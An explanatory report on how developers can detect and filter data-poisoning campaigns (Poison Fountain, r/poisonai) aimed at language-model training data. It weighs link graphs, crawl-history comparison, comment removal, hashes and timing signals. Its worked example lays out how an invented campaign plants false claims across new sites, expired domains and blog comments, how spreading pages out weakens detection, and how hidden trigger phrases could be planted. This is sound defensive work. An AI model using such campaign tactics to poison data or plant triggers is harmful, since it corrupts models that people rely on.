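A link graph is a map of which websites link to which. Search engines have used link graphs for more than twenty years to find link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to look important. Common Crawl publishes a link graph, so a developer can search for suspicious groups of sites without building the graph first.

This should work well against Poison Fountain in its basic form. Participating websites hide links to the campaign's text, so they share an unusual link destination. A site that serves the text from its own address has no such link. Planted comments don't show up in the graph either, unless they contain links.

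Sites in a campaign may also share a server, a registration date or the code that counts their visitors. A shared server is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers on the same machine. Nobody appears to have measured how much poisoned data either method would remove from a pretraining corpus.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust content only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. The difficulty is that a copy of a false story can look like confirmation. According to The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies*, DuckDuckGo's AI seems to have made this mistake with a fake news site's copy of the rabies hoax.

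Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) quotes the security specialist Teddy Ferdinand, who points out that ten pages repeating one lie are not ten independent sources, since they may all derive from a single post. A developer should therefore group pages with similar wording, find the earliest and count the group as one source.

Language models can reword a claim so thoroughly that comparing the wording won't reveal the copies. The developer would then have to extract and compare the claims themselves, which takes far more computing power. Matching text is also common on honest sites, because many newspapers print the same agency reports. Requiring several independent sources would remove much true local history and a lot of text in languages that have few websites.

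### Comparing a page with its earlier versions

Most pages that carry planted comments existed before the campaign began. Graf and colleagues propose comparing each page with its copies in earlier crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk, but they have not tested this.

Some current pipelines may favor poisoned versions of a page over clean ones. Dolma 3's pipeline keeps the newest of several near-copies, so if somebody adds a short comment to an old article, it would probably keep the version with the comment and discard the one without it. Keeping the oldest version would avoid this but would lose corrections and updates. A compromise would be to keep the newest version but leave out comments that have appeared since the last crawl.

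The comparison does not work on a page with no earlier version. It also produces many false alarms, because active blogs constantly get new comments.

### Treating comments separately

Graf and colleagues also suggest identifying comments during text extraction, then either removing them or filtering them separately. A planted comment would then no longer pass the filter just because it appears with a well-written article, and the developer would still keep the article.

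WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so software that recognises its page layout would find most of them. Safer default settings in WordPress could also prevent many automated posts from appearing.

A cruder version of their proposal would drop every page that lets people comment without an account. About 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those need no account, so this would remove

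0.034 × 0.23 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8% of all pages.

Removing comments is a small loss for a large corpus, but it would be a mistake on forums, where the comments are the whole content.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Some datasets consist of links to files, and a hash of each file reveals any later change to it. Carlini and colleagues describe hashes as perfect protection against later replacement, provided the maintainer computed them before the attack. If a file was already poisoned when its hash was computed, the hash will still match.

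People also have to run the check. Two older face datasets had hashes from the start, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would reject fewer harmless pictures, but the researchers advise against relying on it because attackers can alter a poisoned picture until it passes.

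For Wikipedia, the researchers estimated how much random order and delay would help. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, the share it protected would be

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 90%.

Random order does not make poisoning easier, even though the 10% left over is larger than the 6.5% of well-timed edits that Carlini and colleagues expected to succeed without any defence. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, and the researchers calculated the two figures differently, so comparing them does not show how much the defence helps.

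Holding back each copy is more thorough. On the English Wikipedia, editors would have undone 90% of bad edits after a day, compared with 50% after five minutes. During the wait, the program should accept changes only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the time to delete good text.

Both defences are weaker if an attacker uses many accounts to restore a deleted edit, or chooses articles or languages with few editors. Neither catches a plausible falsehood that nobody questions. Waiting could still help on the open web, even though it has no editors. A developer who left new pages out of the corpus for six months would have time to learn about hoaxes and update blocklists, though the model would know less about recent events.

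### Following an invented campaign

Suppose a group wants models to learn the wrong year for the bridge. Within two weeks it puts that year on 500 pages across 40 domains: 300 pages on 25 new sites, 100 on five expired domains it has bought, and 100 on ten established blogs, where it posts one comment under each of 100 articles. The blogs' moderators delete 40 of the comments before a crawler arrives, which leaves 460 poisoned pages.

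| Check | What the developer sees | Poisoned pages flagged | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Nothing, because no list includes these sites yet | 0 | – |
| Domain history | 25 domains are new and five have changed hands | 400 | Every honest new website |
| Links and servers | 20 of the new sites share a server and link to one another | 240 | Customers of one small hosting company |
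| Earlier crawls | Old blog articles have new comments | 60 | Any active blog |
| Matching claims | The same wrong year appears in similar words | Up to 460 | An old error that quiz sites copy |
| Timing | The wrong year suddenly becomes common | Up to 460 | News coverage of an anniversary |

Timing gives the strongest signal here, but using it takes care. Suppose the wrong year normally appears on two new pages every two weeks. If such pages appear independently, the chance of seeing ten or more in two weeks is about one in 21,500. A developer who tracked ten million statements like this one would get about 465 such alarms every two weeks by chance alone, and many more from real news.

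A jump from two pages to 460 is far beyond chance, and the shared server makes an innocent explanation unlikely. A reviewer would also have 40 websites to check instead of 460 pages. If the group had spread the same pages over two years, only about nine would have appeared every two weeks. The timing would then be a much weaker clue, but the reviewer could still use the links and the shared server.

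The developer could safely drop the 400 pages on the group's own sites. It should remove only the comments from the ten blogs, since the bloggers did nothing wrong.

Investigators could detect a hidden trigger by looking for a shared phrase instead of a shared claim. An unusual phrase that appears on 40 seemingly unrelated sites within the same two weeks is suspicious, whatever the rest of each page is about. Detecting hidden triggers matters more than detecting false claims about well-known facts, because a trigger probably takes far fewer pages to plant.

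### What platforms do

Unlike a crawler, a platform can see when an account was opened and which accounts vote together. Reddit announced in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day and cancelled nearly two million fake votes.

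Reddit also reported that users saw 20% less spam. The Star and Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* describe this as a drop from the same quarter a year earlier, while Engadget describes it as a drop from the previous three months. Reddit attributes the rise in detections mainly to better tools. All these numbers count what Reddit caught, so they do not measure how much spam it missed or how many genuine posts it removed.

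Reddit examines accounts from creation and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour. PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* explains that new accounts are a useful signal because older accounts cost more, so spammers usually register new ones in bulk. But Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* reports that some sellers "warm up" accounts with ordinary posts before using them, and others pay real people.

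Volunteer moderators look for accounts that resume posting after a long silence, post repetitively or take part in an odd mix of communities. Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, which makes those signs harder for volunteers to see, though its automated systems do not depend on that setting. One moderator quoted by Jacobs also worries about punishing people who meant no harm.

Reddit is also labeling automated accounts and plans to verify that users are human without learning their identities, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. This could make it harder to plant comments with bots, but it would do little about r/poisonai if its members are people who write their own jokes.

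r/poisonai was still open in mid-August 2026, two months after the rabies hoax. Reddit may regard its posts as satire, but the statement it gave Gray includes no decision about the community. The forum's moderator gave Exame a less playful motive, saying that he started it because he hates generative AI.

Developers can deal with an open forum more easily than a hidden one because they can exclude its address and use its posts as samples. Knowing a joke's origin also helps with retrieval. When Exame searched Google for "Dr. Poi Sonai", an expert invented on r/poisonai, the AI answer correctly described him as a fictional character and an internet meme, but its listed sources included a site for booking medical appointments.

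Kumari notes that OpenAI and Google have licences to use Reddit's content. Such a licence could give a developer the age of each account and a list of posts Reddit later removed as spam, but it is unclear whether these licences do.

### Official guidance and the law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. It discusses expired domains and badly timed snapshots, and advises organisations to use reliable sources, verify hashes and keep a signed, append-only record of where data came from.

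The guidance is voluntary, and it suits a bank training a model on its own records better than a company crawling the web. A hash can show that a crawled page has not changed since the company saved it, but nobody can vouch for the content of billions of pages.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025. It defines availability poisoning as making a model worse in general, targeted poisoning as changing its output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning as making it respond to a hidden trigger. False claims fall roughly under targeted poisoning. The taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary and describes possible defences, but it creates no legal duty.

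The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions data poisoning, but the duty it imposes is narrower than The Conversation's account suggests. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to include measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A general chatbot does not automatically count as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately assess serious risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but those provisions do not mention poisoned web pages.

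The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. A campaign with a dozen pages on each site would probably not appear on the list.

### What laboratories disclose

The leading laboratories reveal little about how they screen training data for poison. The documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released with their main models in 2025 describe filtering in general terms, such as removing duplicates, poor-quality pages or harmful material. OpenAI also reported filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, and Anthropic published an experiment with a similar filter, but these filters screen for dangerous subjects rather than poison.

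None of the three companies seems to have published how much planted text its screening catches, or whether it looks for groups of connected websites. Islam and Zaman found that developers of open-weight models also often disclose little about where their data came from.

In January 2026, Forethought's note suggested that frontier companies were probably auditing their finished models without keeping the tamper-proof record of training data that it recommends. This was a guess, since the companies have not said whether they keep one. Without such a record, a company that found a planted claim in its model might be unable to check whether the same group had planted anything else.

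Laboratories have a reason to keep some details of their screening secret, since Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study the published tools of open-data projects and choose their targets accordingly. But a company could report how effective its screening is without revealing its methods. For example, it could add a thousand harmless marked documents, spread across many websites, to its raw crawl and publish how many reached the finished corpus.
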